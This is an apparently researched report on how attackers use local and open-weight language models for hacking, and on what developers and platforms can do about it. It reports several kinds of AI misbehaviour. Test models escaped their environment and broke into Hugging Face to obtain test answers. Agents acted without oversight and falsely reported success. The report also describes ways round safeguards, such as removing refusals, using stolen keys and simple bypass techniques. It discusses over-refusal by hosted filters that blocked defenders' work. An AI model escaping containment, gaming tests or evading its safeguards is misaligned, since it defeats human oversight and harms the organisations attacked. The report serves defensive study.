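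Models may help experts more than beginners because the results depend on the skill of the person directing them. Tang and colleagues found that people experienced in using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. Security experts told the assistant what they had already noticed and gave it the relevant output, while beginners followed a wrong idea for a long time or kept asking for the answer. Repeated requests worked only 13% of the time. But the study had 41 participants and no control group, so it shows who did well with AI but not how much of their success came from it.

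Experts also have more to gain from speed. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work at a larger scale. Anthropic's example is an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign received the highest possible risk score although it used no more techniques than a medium-risk attacker would. It differed in how the attackers had organised an AI agent to run the operation. Uren thinks open-weight models also speed up expert work already, but cannot yet run a whole campaign by themselves.

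Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 that did not, in a November 2025 contest with 36 challenges.

| Teams compared | AI-assisted teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

Among more skilled teams, AI gave a smaller advantage in problems solved but a larger one in speed, reaching 4.1 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box sells security training. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The overall figure of 3.2 also includes teams that solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. The speed results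 are also uncertain. The company reports that AI-assisted teams were 1.4 times as fast overall, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

Ratios like these also tend to favour weaker teams, because a team that already solves half of the challenges can at most double its score. The group with the smaller ratio can still gain more percentage points. With invented starting rates, a team that solves 5% of challenges and improves 3.2-fold reaches 16%, a gain of 11 points, while a team that starts at 50% and improves 1.69-fold reaches about 85%, a gain of about 35 points.

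The number of successful attacks matters more to society than attackers' speed or success rate. Suppose an expert breaks into five networks a month, and a model lets them work four times as fast. They would then break into 15 more networks a month. If a model raises novices' chance of success by 18 percentage points and each novice makes one attempt a month, it would take about 83 novices to add as many break-ins. The fourfold speedup comes from Hack The Box and the 18 points from RAND, and neither figure came from attacks on real networks. Still, the example shows that whether helping experts or novices leads to more break-ins depends on how many novices would try, which none of the studies measured.

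Novices at hacking also differ in how much they know about AI. In the university contest, 64% of participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those who knew little about either solved one challenge or none. People new to using AI also had more trouble with safeguards, with 91% of the errors safeguards caused occurring in their conversations. These users are the least likely to get a local model running properly and the least able to spot its mistakes, even though they might seem to have the most to gain from one that never refuses.

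Small models probably increase experts' advantage over beginners. In the Vienna experiments, small models solved most cases only when they had a hint as well as a better harness. An experienced attacker can often supply such a hint and notice when the model wrongly reports success, while a beginner can do neither. But experienced attackers also have the best alternatives, since they can rent a server for a larger open model or word a request so that a host accepts it. A small local model is therefore most useful to a skilled person with a particular reason to keep their work off anyone else's machines.

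## What have attackers done with local models?

The public record contains one well-documented case of someone attacking real organisations with models on hardware he controlled. In several other attacks that sound similar, the model ran on a company's service or a stranger's server. The cases need sorting by whose machine ran the model, because that affects who can see and stop the misuse.

### The BOSSAI case

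*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes an operator in Taiwan who directed 12 AI agents at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The researchers found his server, which at first looked like a badly configured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, including his command history, the agents' conversations and data from his victims, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The researchers could therefore read his instructions to the models and their answers.

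Hosted models helped the attacker build his infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a flaw. Several asked for proof that he had permission and refused when he gave none. Open-source models from Chinese companies also refused, and lectured him on the law. He then turned to local models with their safety training removed, which Acronis found were less effective and limited by a lack of computing power.

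He used local graphics processors, a fleet of virtual servers and rented computing, according to *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026). The case shows what one person did without a model provider's consent, but it doesn't establish that a single gaming PC would have been enough.

Nine of the 12 agents were active in the period that the researchers examined. Some maintained servers, while others scanned for weaknesses, wrote reports or carried out attacks. The agents could not communicate with each other, so the operator pasted one agent's report into another. He had also told them not to bother him, so they made decisions he might not have made. One agent came across a Honduran military machine during a search related to Mexico and dropped it as outside its assignment.

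The agents made many of the mistakes that small models make in laboratory tests. They reported flaws that did not exist, mistook failed tests for successes, and produced more output than one person could check. Lagonsin reports that more than half of the serious findings from one of the operator's testing tools were false.

Some of the attacks worked anyway. The table combines results from The Hacker News and Lagonsin.

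| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch system in Taipei | Agents extracted case records covering seven districts, with times, incident types and street-level locations |
| Taipei fire department's patient platform | Agents found heart readings and ambulance video from 2018 that anyone could view without logging in |
| Supplier of fire-dispatch technology | Agents logged in with a default password and reached at least 18 database tables, but an attempt to go further failed |
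| National disaster-response centre | A scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist |
| National fire agency's login portal | Agents guessed at passwords, with no confirmed access |
| Taiwanese lending company | Agents extracted account information |
| Thai universities | Agents took data from three and confirmed flaws at two more |
| Mexican households | The operator compiled about 206,800 phone records with names and addresses, and copied roughly 124,000 more from a directory site |

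In total, the agents collected data from or gained access to about ten organisations, a success rate of 5% or less if "hundreds" of targets means at least 200. In Thailand, the operator picked out 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three of the institutions (7%).

How much medical data he stole is uncertain. Acronis lists medical data among the confirmed thefts in its summary, but The Hacker News points out that in the detailed account of the patient platform, Acronis says only that the records were exposed.

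The break-ins relied on ordinary weaknesses. The fire-dispatch supplier had left a default password in place. The lender and the universities had websites vulnerable to SQL injection, a long-known flaw in which a site passes a visitor's text to its database as a command. Conventional scanners look for both, so the operator might have found some of these openings without a language model. The researchers say AI gave him greater reach but did not make him more sophisticated. Measuring the marginal risk would require an estimate of how many of the ten organisations he would have reached with ordinary tools alone, and nobody has made one.

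When hosts refused his requests, the attacker in this case fell back on worse models. This slowed him down and led to errors, but it did not stop him. The hacker in Uren's example got what he wanted from hosted models, so he didn't need a local one.

### One operator or three?

Acronis attributes the whole campaign to one man and could not identify a goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. The Hacker News reports that the researchers are highly confident he worked alone from Hualien, a city in eastern Taiwan. Less than two weeks after Acronis's report, the Taiwanese authorities gave a different account.

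*駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects three men of setting up BOSSAI on servers abroad. From April 2026, they allegedly used it to take details of cardiac arrests from the dispatch systems of national and local fire services. The bureau says they sold the details to undertakers, who could then approach the families before competitors did.

The authorities discovered the case differently from the security researchers. Taiwan's public broadcaster says a heated confrontation between an undertaker and a bereaved family in September led to its discovery (詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*). According to the police account in 蕃新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), officers had caught a man who told families that a public agency had sent him to arrange the funeral. They wanted to know how he learned of deaths so quickly, and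 abnormal connections to the fire services' systems helped lead them to the three suspects. The man had allegedly also bought radios programmed to pick up the fire service's channels. The police account does not mention AI.

A court ordered two of the three suspects detained, and the third is free on bail. None has been convicted. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) cautions that nothing yet shows the three took part in everything the researchers documented.

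The two accounts may also describe partly different activity. The researchers observed the system for 12 days, while the authorities date the attacks from April. The researchers found no confirmed access through the national fire agency's login portal, but the police believe the group got into the agency's systems. If the police are right, the count of about ten organisations leaves out at least one successful break-in.

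### PromptLock and PROMPTSTEAL

Two cases from 2025 involve malware that uses a language model to write commands at runtime. Only one was a real attack, and it did not use a local model.

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced the discovery of PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware*, PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The model wrote short programs to search a computer's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

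The program proved to be an academic prototype, and there were signs from the start that it was not a criminal operation. ESET found the samples on a service that checks files for malware, and the function for destroying files was unfinished. The payment address in the ransom demand was associated with Bitcoin's anonymous creator. ESET thought the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

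ITPro reports that PromptLock used the model "locally", which could mean on the victim's computer or on the attacker's. The first is unlikely because of the model's size. At 4 bits each, its 20 billion parameters take up at least 10 GB, which is far too much to hide inside malware and more than many office computers could run at a useful speed. The design makes most sense if the model runs on a machine the attacker controls and the infected computer sends requests to it.

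A researcher at Citizen Lab, a group that investigates spyware, said in response to the ESET announcement that ordinary attackers were only beginning to use local AI. PromptLock was poor evidence for this because no attacker had used it, but BOSSAI provided much better evidence fifteen months later.

Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reports that in June 2025 Google saw the Russian government-backed group APT28 using PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware the company had observed querying a language model in live operations. The program was disguised as an image generator. In the background, it used a model to generate commands for collecting information about the computer and copying the user's documents.

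The PROMPTSTEAL malware used an open-weight model through a service run by Hugging Face, so the attackers gave up the privacy of running the model themselves. This is evidence that attackers use open models, though it is an example of hosted-service misuse.

"Open source" can cause the same confusion in news coverage. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* used the phrase in describing an attack in which eight AI models reportedly assembled a hacking tool. The phrase describes how the software is licensed, so readers can't tell from it whether the models ran on the attackers' own machines.

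### Other people's servers

Some attackers look for models that other people have left open to the internet and use those instead of running their own or paying a company to run one. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking", a term that also covers using stolen access keys for commercial models.

Symantec studied the hijacking of exposed AI models by setting up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs searching for models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files, so the total is not a count of attacks planned with AI.

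In the summer of 2026, one attacking agent sent its full instructions to the decoy, which it treated as a working model. The model was supposed to find targets, break in, steal passwords and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval.

The decoy carried out none of these instructions, so Symantec has good evidence of what the operators wanted, but not of whether a hijacked model could have done it or whether anyone became a victim. In tests, open models stall on long tasks that have far fewer steps than the instructions allowed. The operators also included text meant to overcome a commercial model's refusals, so they evidently expected to reach some hosted models as well as open ones.

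A hijacked server offers some of the advantages of a local model. It hides the attacker's identity, and the attacker needs no account that a provider could ban. The server's owner also pays for the computing. But the owner can notice the extra load and cut off the attacker's access, which nobody can do when the model runs on the attacker's own machine.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of open models that people had left reachable from the internet, according to Reuters' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. About 30% of the host machines were in China and 20% in the United States. In hundreds of cases, someone had deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

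For about a quarter of the models, the researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. That comes to

25% × 7.5% ≈ 1.9%

of all the models they observed. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not read the other three quarters. "Harmful" also covered hate speech, fraud and sexual material as well as hacking, and a prompt that could enable harm does not prove that anyone came to harm.

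SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade compared this unmonitored computing capacity to an iceberg. The survey could detect only machines that accept connections from strangers. It would miss a model on a home computer that doesn't accept them, and a careful criminal has good reason to set up a machine that way.

### Misuse of hosted models

Much more is known about attackers who use hosted models. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 banned accounts and recorded 13,873 observations of attack techniques over a year. These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. It included only those with enough detail to identify the techniques, so the figures don't cover all the misuse that even this one company detected.

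Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their score adds the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. It can be high even with no known victim, so the rise does not show that more attacks succeeded.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a few operations in more detail, which the company chose because they were notable rather than typical. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. He got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. He also took about 140,000 records from a political campaign management platform, and some of those records included people's political opinions.

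This case is comparable to BOSSAI because in both, one attacker, or at most a few, directed AI agents at many targets. The hacktivist got into a third of the organisations on the list, while the BOSSAI operator reached 5% or less of his. The hacktivist's better model may explain some of the difference, which would fit laboratory results. But the hacktivist may also have been more skilled or chosen weaker targets, and the two lists may count targets differently. Anthropic also picked this case partly because so much of the attack succeeded.

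Attackers can also hide without local models, by using stolen access keys to hosted ones. The hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic notes that a stolen key is worth money, and that when an attacker uses it, the computing is billed to the key's owner and the activity looks like the owner's. The host can still see the requests, however, and eventually connect them to a campaign.

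Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar efforts by state-backed and criminal groups, which use automated systems to open accounts in bulk and pool them so that losing one hardly matters. Google also saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits.

This effort is better evidence of what attackers prefer than any count of banned accounts. People who steal keys and register accounts by the hundred could download an open model for free, yet they go to this trouble to use hosted ones. The BOSSAI operator also kept using hosted models for tasks those models would not refuse. However, Google and Anthropic see only the attackers who want a hosted model, so anyone satisfied with a local one from the start would never appear in their reports.

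### Why local misuse rarely comes to light

Even Google can struggle to tell which model an attacker used. Its Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The code had the tidy layout and explanatory notes typical of language models, and a severity rating that the model had apparently invented.

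The group was highly confident that the criminals had used a model, and did not think it was Gemini. Style alone could not show whether they had used another company's hosted model or run one themselves. The case may be an example of local misuse, but nobody outside the criminal group can confirm that.

The other cases came to light in quite different ways:

| Case | Where the model ran | How it came to light | Known effect |
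|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | The operator's own and rented hardware | He left his server exposed, and police separately traced an undertaker's information | About ten organisations affected |
| PromptLock | Probably a machine under the attacker's control | Samples appeared on a malware-checking service | None, as it was a prototype |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face's service | Google analysed the malware | Use in live operations |
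| Agent caught by Symantec | Strangers' servers and accounts | It sent its instructions to a decoy | No confirmed victims |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic's service, through stolen keys | Anthropic investigated | At least 14 organisations breached |
| Zero-day exploit | Unknown | Google found the exploit | Google may have prevented its use |

A provider that hosts a model can search its records for signs of an attack, but when an attacker runs the model locally, the records are on the attacker's computer. Investigators can read them if the attacker leaves the machine exposed or the police seize it. Otherwise, they have to work from what the attack left behind.

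A victim's records usually show that someone broke in, and sometimes from where, but seldom whether a person or a model chose the commands. In Taiwan, abnormal connections helped lead police to the suspects but revealed nothing about the software used to make them. Some attacks that used local models may therefore already be recorded as ordinary break-ins.

The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers noticed the BOSSAI operator because he left his entire operation on an exposed server. Someone who protected their server better might also have managed the agents better, so BOSSAI may understate what a competent attacker can do with local models. But published cases also overrepresent successful attacks, because security companies have little reason to report on someone who ran a local model for a month without breaking into anything.

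### How common is it?

The record proves that local models have played a part in real break-ins. It cannot show how often this happens, because the number of known cases depends on two unknown quantities:

expected known cases = attackers using local models × share who come to light

One known case is compatible with a handful of attackers or with several hundred, because nobody knows what share of attackers are discovered. If BOSSAI is the only such case to surface in a year, the expected number of discovered cases could still be as high as 5.6, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That would mean up to 56 attackers if one in ten is discovered, or about 560 if one in a hundred is.

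For the same reason, the comparison between 832 banned accounts and the single case of BOSSAI doesn't show that attackers rarely use local models. If 832 attackers used local models and one in a thousand were discovered, we would expect fewer than one known case. But the difficulty of detecting such attackers isn't evidence that there are many of them.

Criminal investigations could provide better evidence. Taiwanese police seized computers and phones from the BOSSAI suspects and others in November. If investigators in such cases recorded which models were on seized machines and what the owners had used them for, they would learn about attackers who never left a server exposed. The sample would still include only people who got caught, but it would not depend on a model provider noticing them first.

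## What can a developer do before releasing weights, and what survives release?

Developers can't monitor how people use an open-weight model on their own computers, so they have to take steps to limit misuse before releasing it. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove that training. CAISI therefore cautions, in reporting its tests of how well GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts, that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of its score.

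Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open weights. The problems cover training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and tracking models after release. Developers can try several measures, but most of the evidence that any of them lasts comes from subjects other than hacking.

### Unrestricted models in circulation

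Few people need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because others publish models with the refusals already removed. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,000 models that their publishers had labelled as unrestricted, and that users downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the busiest month.

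These figures are a poor measure of criminal demand. ThreatDown, a security company, relied on the publishers' own labels, which don't show how well a model works or what people do with it. One person can also download many files, or the same file many times. Some members of the Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues studied wanted unfiltered models for horror stories and erotica. But the count shows that someone who wants a model without refusals can get one with no special skill. The BOSSAI operator used models of this kind, though they were less effective than the hosted models that had refused his requests.

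Some of these files are dangerous to the people who download them. In November 2026 the security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that someone had rigged to attack users, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Malspark looked for particular kinds of tampering and may have missed others. All five repositories offered "uncensored" models, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times. Downloading or loading a file did not by itself infect a computer, so the number of victims is unknown and probably lower. Both criminals and security researchers are at risk, since either may download an unrestricted model from a publisher they don't know.

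### Weak refusals in the original models

Removing refusals matters only if the model would have refused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the same benchmark with it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so SaferAI's tasks may have read more like ordinary security work.

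Stricter refusals would not necessarily help. The developer of an open-weight model can't check users' identities, as a hosting service can, to tell a professional tester from a criminal. Attackers can download a version without the refusals, so stricter ones mainly hinder legitimate users, including defenders who use the published version. Refusals still deter people who act on impulse, and they still work on the developer's own service.

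Refusals only hide skills the model already has, so a developer who wants a lasting effect has to change what the model can do.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers searched for documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to decide which of those to remove. The models trained on the filtered text showed much less knowledge of dangerous biology but did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

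The researchers then took the attacker's part and tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models still resisted after further training on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had given way with less than a tenth as much effort. Since the original training used about 550 billion tokens, the attempt to undo the filtering took

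300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

of the original quantity of text. An attacker would therefore find filtering much harder to reverse than a refusal, but would still need nothing like the resources required to build the model. The attacker would also have to find the missing text, and might need some expertise to choose it.

One clear weakness of filtering was that the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt. A model with a search tool could look up what its developer had left out.

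This weakness matters more in hacking, because an attacking agent gets much of its information by reading the target's code and the output of commands it runs. The developer of a filtered model cannot control any of this material.

Hacking is also harder than dangerous biology to separate from legitimate work. A programmer fixing a memory error needs to understand how it arises and which inputs trigger it, and someone writing an exploit starts from the same knowledge. A filter strict enough to remove that knowledge would also remove much of what a model needs to write secure programs. Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology too, but the filtered models show that a developer can remove a good deal of it without obvious damage to the rest.

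Even ordinary code can help a model in a security test. In Irregular's study, GLM-5.3 used code it had memorized from open-source software, which no developer of a coding model would want to leave out of the training data.

Filtering the pretraining text can't remove skills that a model learns later. GLM-5.3 acquired much of its hacking skill after pretraining, by practicing programming and security tasks. Zhipu could have left out the security tasks, but the model would then have been less useful to people who look for flaws in their own software, and the programming tasks might have taught it some of the same skills anyway.

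A narrower filter might still help. A developer could remove collections of working exploits and malware source code from the training data while keeping general security material. The effect could be greatest on small models, which already store fewer facts, because someone using one offline would have to supply the missing documents. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this, as it covered only biology.

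### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated tampering while they trained the model. At each stage they made a temporary copy, tried to undo its safeguards, measured how much protection was left, and adjusted the original so that more would survive the next attempt. In simplified form, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

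*L*(ordinary ability of θ) + λ × average of *L*(safety of θ after tampering)

where *L* is a measure of error. The first term keeps the model useful. The second penalises protection that disappears under the simulated attacks, and the number λ sets how much weight that has against usefulness. The researchers applied the method to hacking as well as to biology and chemistry, and the safeguards withstood many of their attempts to remove them.

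A developer can only train against attacks it has thought of. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the test conditions could make the protection fail, and warned that such evaluations easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer has to guard against every attempt anyone might make after release, because one person who succeeds can share the result with everyone else.

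A developer using tamper resistance must also still decide what the model should be unable to do. If it can't separate attack from defence well enough to filter its data, it will have the same difficulty writing the safety term in the formula.

### Testing before release

A developer can test how much harm a determined attacker could do with the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then decide whether to publish. Testing doesn't change the weights, so its value depends on whether it finds what the model can do and whether the developer is willing to act on the result.

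Japan's AI Safety Institute came close to a badly misleading result with GLM-5.3. It ran the model on ExploitBench's 41 flaws, for which the score goes up to 16. In the first round, according to 日本時事新聞, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and the older GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80, so the new model looked much the less dangerous of the two. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings in the harness, all to do with how it handled the model's reasoning, and ran both models again:

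| Average score out of 16 | First round | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 |

The second score is nearly 14 times the first, with no change to the model, and puts GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 5.22. A developer who stopped after the first round could have sincerely believed the model was harmless and released it. The institute caught the problem because the result contradicted other groups' reports, but a developer testing a new model before release has no such reports to check against. As the institute points out, users can change the tools and instructions around an open-weight model, so a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

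Developers can afford this kind of test. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost $679. The test results are limited, though, because the flaws were already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training, and because the test used the browser's JavaScript engine without the protections that surround it in a real browser.

Testing can also be hazardous, because a developer has to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI did this in July 2026 with several models, including one it had not yet released. According to ThreatDown, the models used an unknown flaw to reach the internet from the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. A developer preparing an open release needs to contain its tests at least as well as a company that only hosts its models.

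### Licences

A licence can set conditions on the use of a model without changing the model itself. GLM-5.3's licence lets almost anyone use, alter, share and sell the model. The German news site KIberblick reports in *GLM-5.3* that the exception is companies that offer models to others as a service and belong to a group with revenue above $10 billion in twelve months. They must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use, and Zhipu decides what the review covers.

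Breaching a licence will not deter an attacker who already intends to break the law, and this clause applies only to the largest cloud companies. A review could require those companies to screen requests, which would matter because they could offer the model to millions of customers, but they are also the hosts most likely to have their own monitoring. The clause does not cover smaller hosts, where an attacker might expect less scrutiny, or anyone who runs the model privately. Zhipu also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under a standard open-source licence without this clause.

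### The GLM-5.3 delay

Staged release means giving access in steps and publishing the weights late or never. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried a short version when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told them that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

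Zhipu withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the first day, as the Chinese outlet DoNews reported in *GLM-5.3*. The cheapest subscription cost $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users. During those two weeks, Zhipu therefore had the same controls as any company that hosts a model, including the power to close accounts.

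According to DoNews, Zhipu wanted to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the model when someone downloads it, and Axios reported that Zhipu acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

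Zhipu released the weights on the evening of 28 August. According to IT Home's report *GLM-5.3*, Li Zixuan of Zhipu said the company had spent the two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, but Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives no results from it. The card lists an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, the same figure Zhipu had announced two weeks earlier. Either the hardening did not change that score or the company did not measure it again.

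Outside groups have since tested the model:

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, figure first given on 14 August | ExploitBench, three rounds per task combined | About 8.7 out of 16 |
| CAISI, September | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 out of 16 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | ExploitBench, one attempt | 8.34 out of 16 |
| Irregular, October | 13 multistage attack scenarios | No refusals |
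| Anthropic, September | Simple ways around the safeguards | Successful 64% to 100% of the time |

Zhipu's and CAISI's results are the most comparable because both gave the model three attempts at each task. CAISI's score after release was higher than Zhipu's score before release. Japan's institute came close to Zhipu's score with a single attempt. Differences in the harness could shift the scores by about a point either way, but there is no sign that the hardening reduced the model's ability to write exploits.

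It may have made the model refuse more often, but nobody has published the model's refusal rate for 14 August. Even if it did, the refusals were still weak at the end of the month. Irregular used the officially released weights, and Pogorelec reports that the model refused none of the 13 scenarios. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests, using techniques that did not work on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor and chose which techniques to try, so its numbers deserve some caution, but Irregular's result agrees with them.

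The delay changed little in the model that outsiders can detect, but it could still have given defenders a head start. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that Zhipu's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. The delay gave the owners of the affected software time to repair it, but two weeks is short, because someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders since April 2026, and they have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through that programme. They had about five months with the model before Anthropic judged that one with similar abilities was available to anyone.

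A head start also depends on what competitors do. If another company publishes an equally capable open model during the delay, attackers can use that one, and the company that waited loses customers without any security benefit. A delay is more useful when several developers agree on it, or when the model is well ahead of other open models, as GLM-5.3 was in exploit writing. Zhipu could have withheld the weights for months, and its model would still have led on ExploitBench for some of that time.

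Hardware limited the immediate effect of the release. KIberblick lists compressed versions of GLM-5.3 ranging from 217 GB to 801 GB, and expects the smallest to lose considerable quality. An Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory, at about €10,000, could just about load a 4-bit version. KIberblick argues that anyone who can afford such a machine could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest. That argument is weaker for attackers who have been blocked by hosted providers or want to avoid them.

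### What platforms can do

Most people get open models from a few large sites, and these sites have powers that the developer gives up at release. They can delete a file, add a warning to it, leave it out of search results, or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. They can also see which models are popular and which were built from others.

ThreatDown could count unrestricted models because their publishers labeled them as such, and the same labels also help users find them. If Hugging Face banned the labels, casual users would have more trouble finding these models. But publishers could keep uploading them without labels, and then neither the platform nor outside researchers would know how many there were.

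Deleting the models would also affect the malware analysts and novelists who have good reasons to want them. A platform that only hosts files can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, so it has to judge each model by its description and contents.

Removing a file is much easier to justify when it attacks its own users, but moderation still misses some of these files. The five malicious models that malspark described were all still online on 27 November, and neither antivirus programs nor the usual scanners for model files had flagged them. One of the two accounts was new and had created 14 repositories in a single day, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. Platforms could use visible warning signs like these to hold uploads for review. Platforms and users could also adopt malspark's free scanner, which checks for this kind of tampering without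 running the model.

Copies are the larger obstacle. By early September, Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, 37 compressed versions and three that others had trained further. The platform could remove all the versions that it has linked to the original, but it can't reach the downloads or the copies that people have put elsewhere. One of the accounts that malspark identified had already placed a malicious model on a second distribution service. Suppose ten separate services each hold a copy, and each has a 90% chance of finding and deleting it. The chance that at least one copy survives is

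1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An attacker needs only one copy. The calculation assumes that the services act independently, and they would do better if they shared lists of files to remove. But someone can get around a simple list by altering a file slightly, and anyone who kept a copy can upload it again under another name.

Removal can still hinder people with little skill or patience, who tend to take what the main site offers, but it does very little to stop a skilled attacker who knows where else to look. It works better when the platform acts quickly, because far fewer copies exist in the first hours than after a month. Reviewing a dangerous model before it goes online would be easier still, but the platform needs the developer's test results to do that, and Zhipu has not published the results of its safety evaluation.

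Platforms that run models for customers as well as storing the files have all the usual controls of a host. Classifiers for screening requests are becoming available as open models. The French company Mistral has released a small one, Shieldstral, that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web.

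## What do defenders gain from open models, and what must they do differently?

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to rely on one of the open models it hosts. Over a weekend, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents took several credentials, spread to several internal groups of machines and reached a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents ran on its own models.

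Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort real alarms from daily noise, detected the intrusion. The investigators then had to search a log of more than 17,000 events to find out which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The credentials in the log also never left the company.

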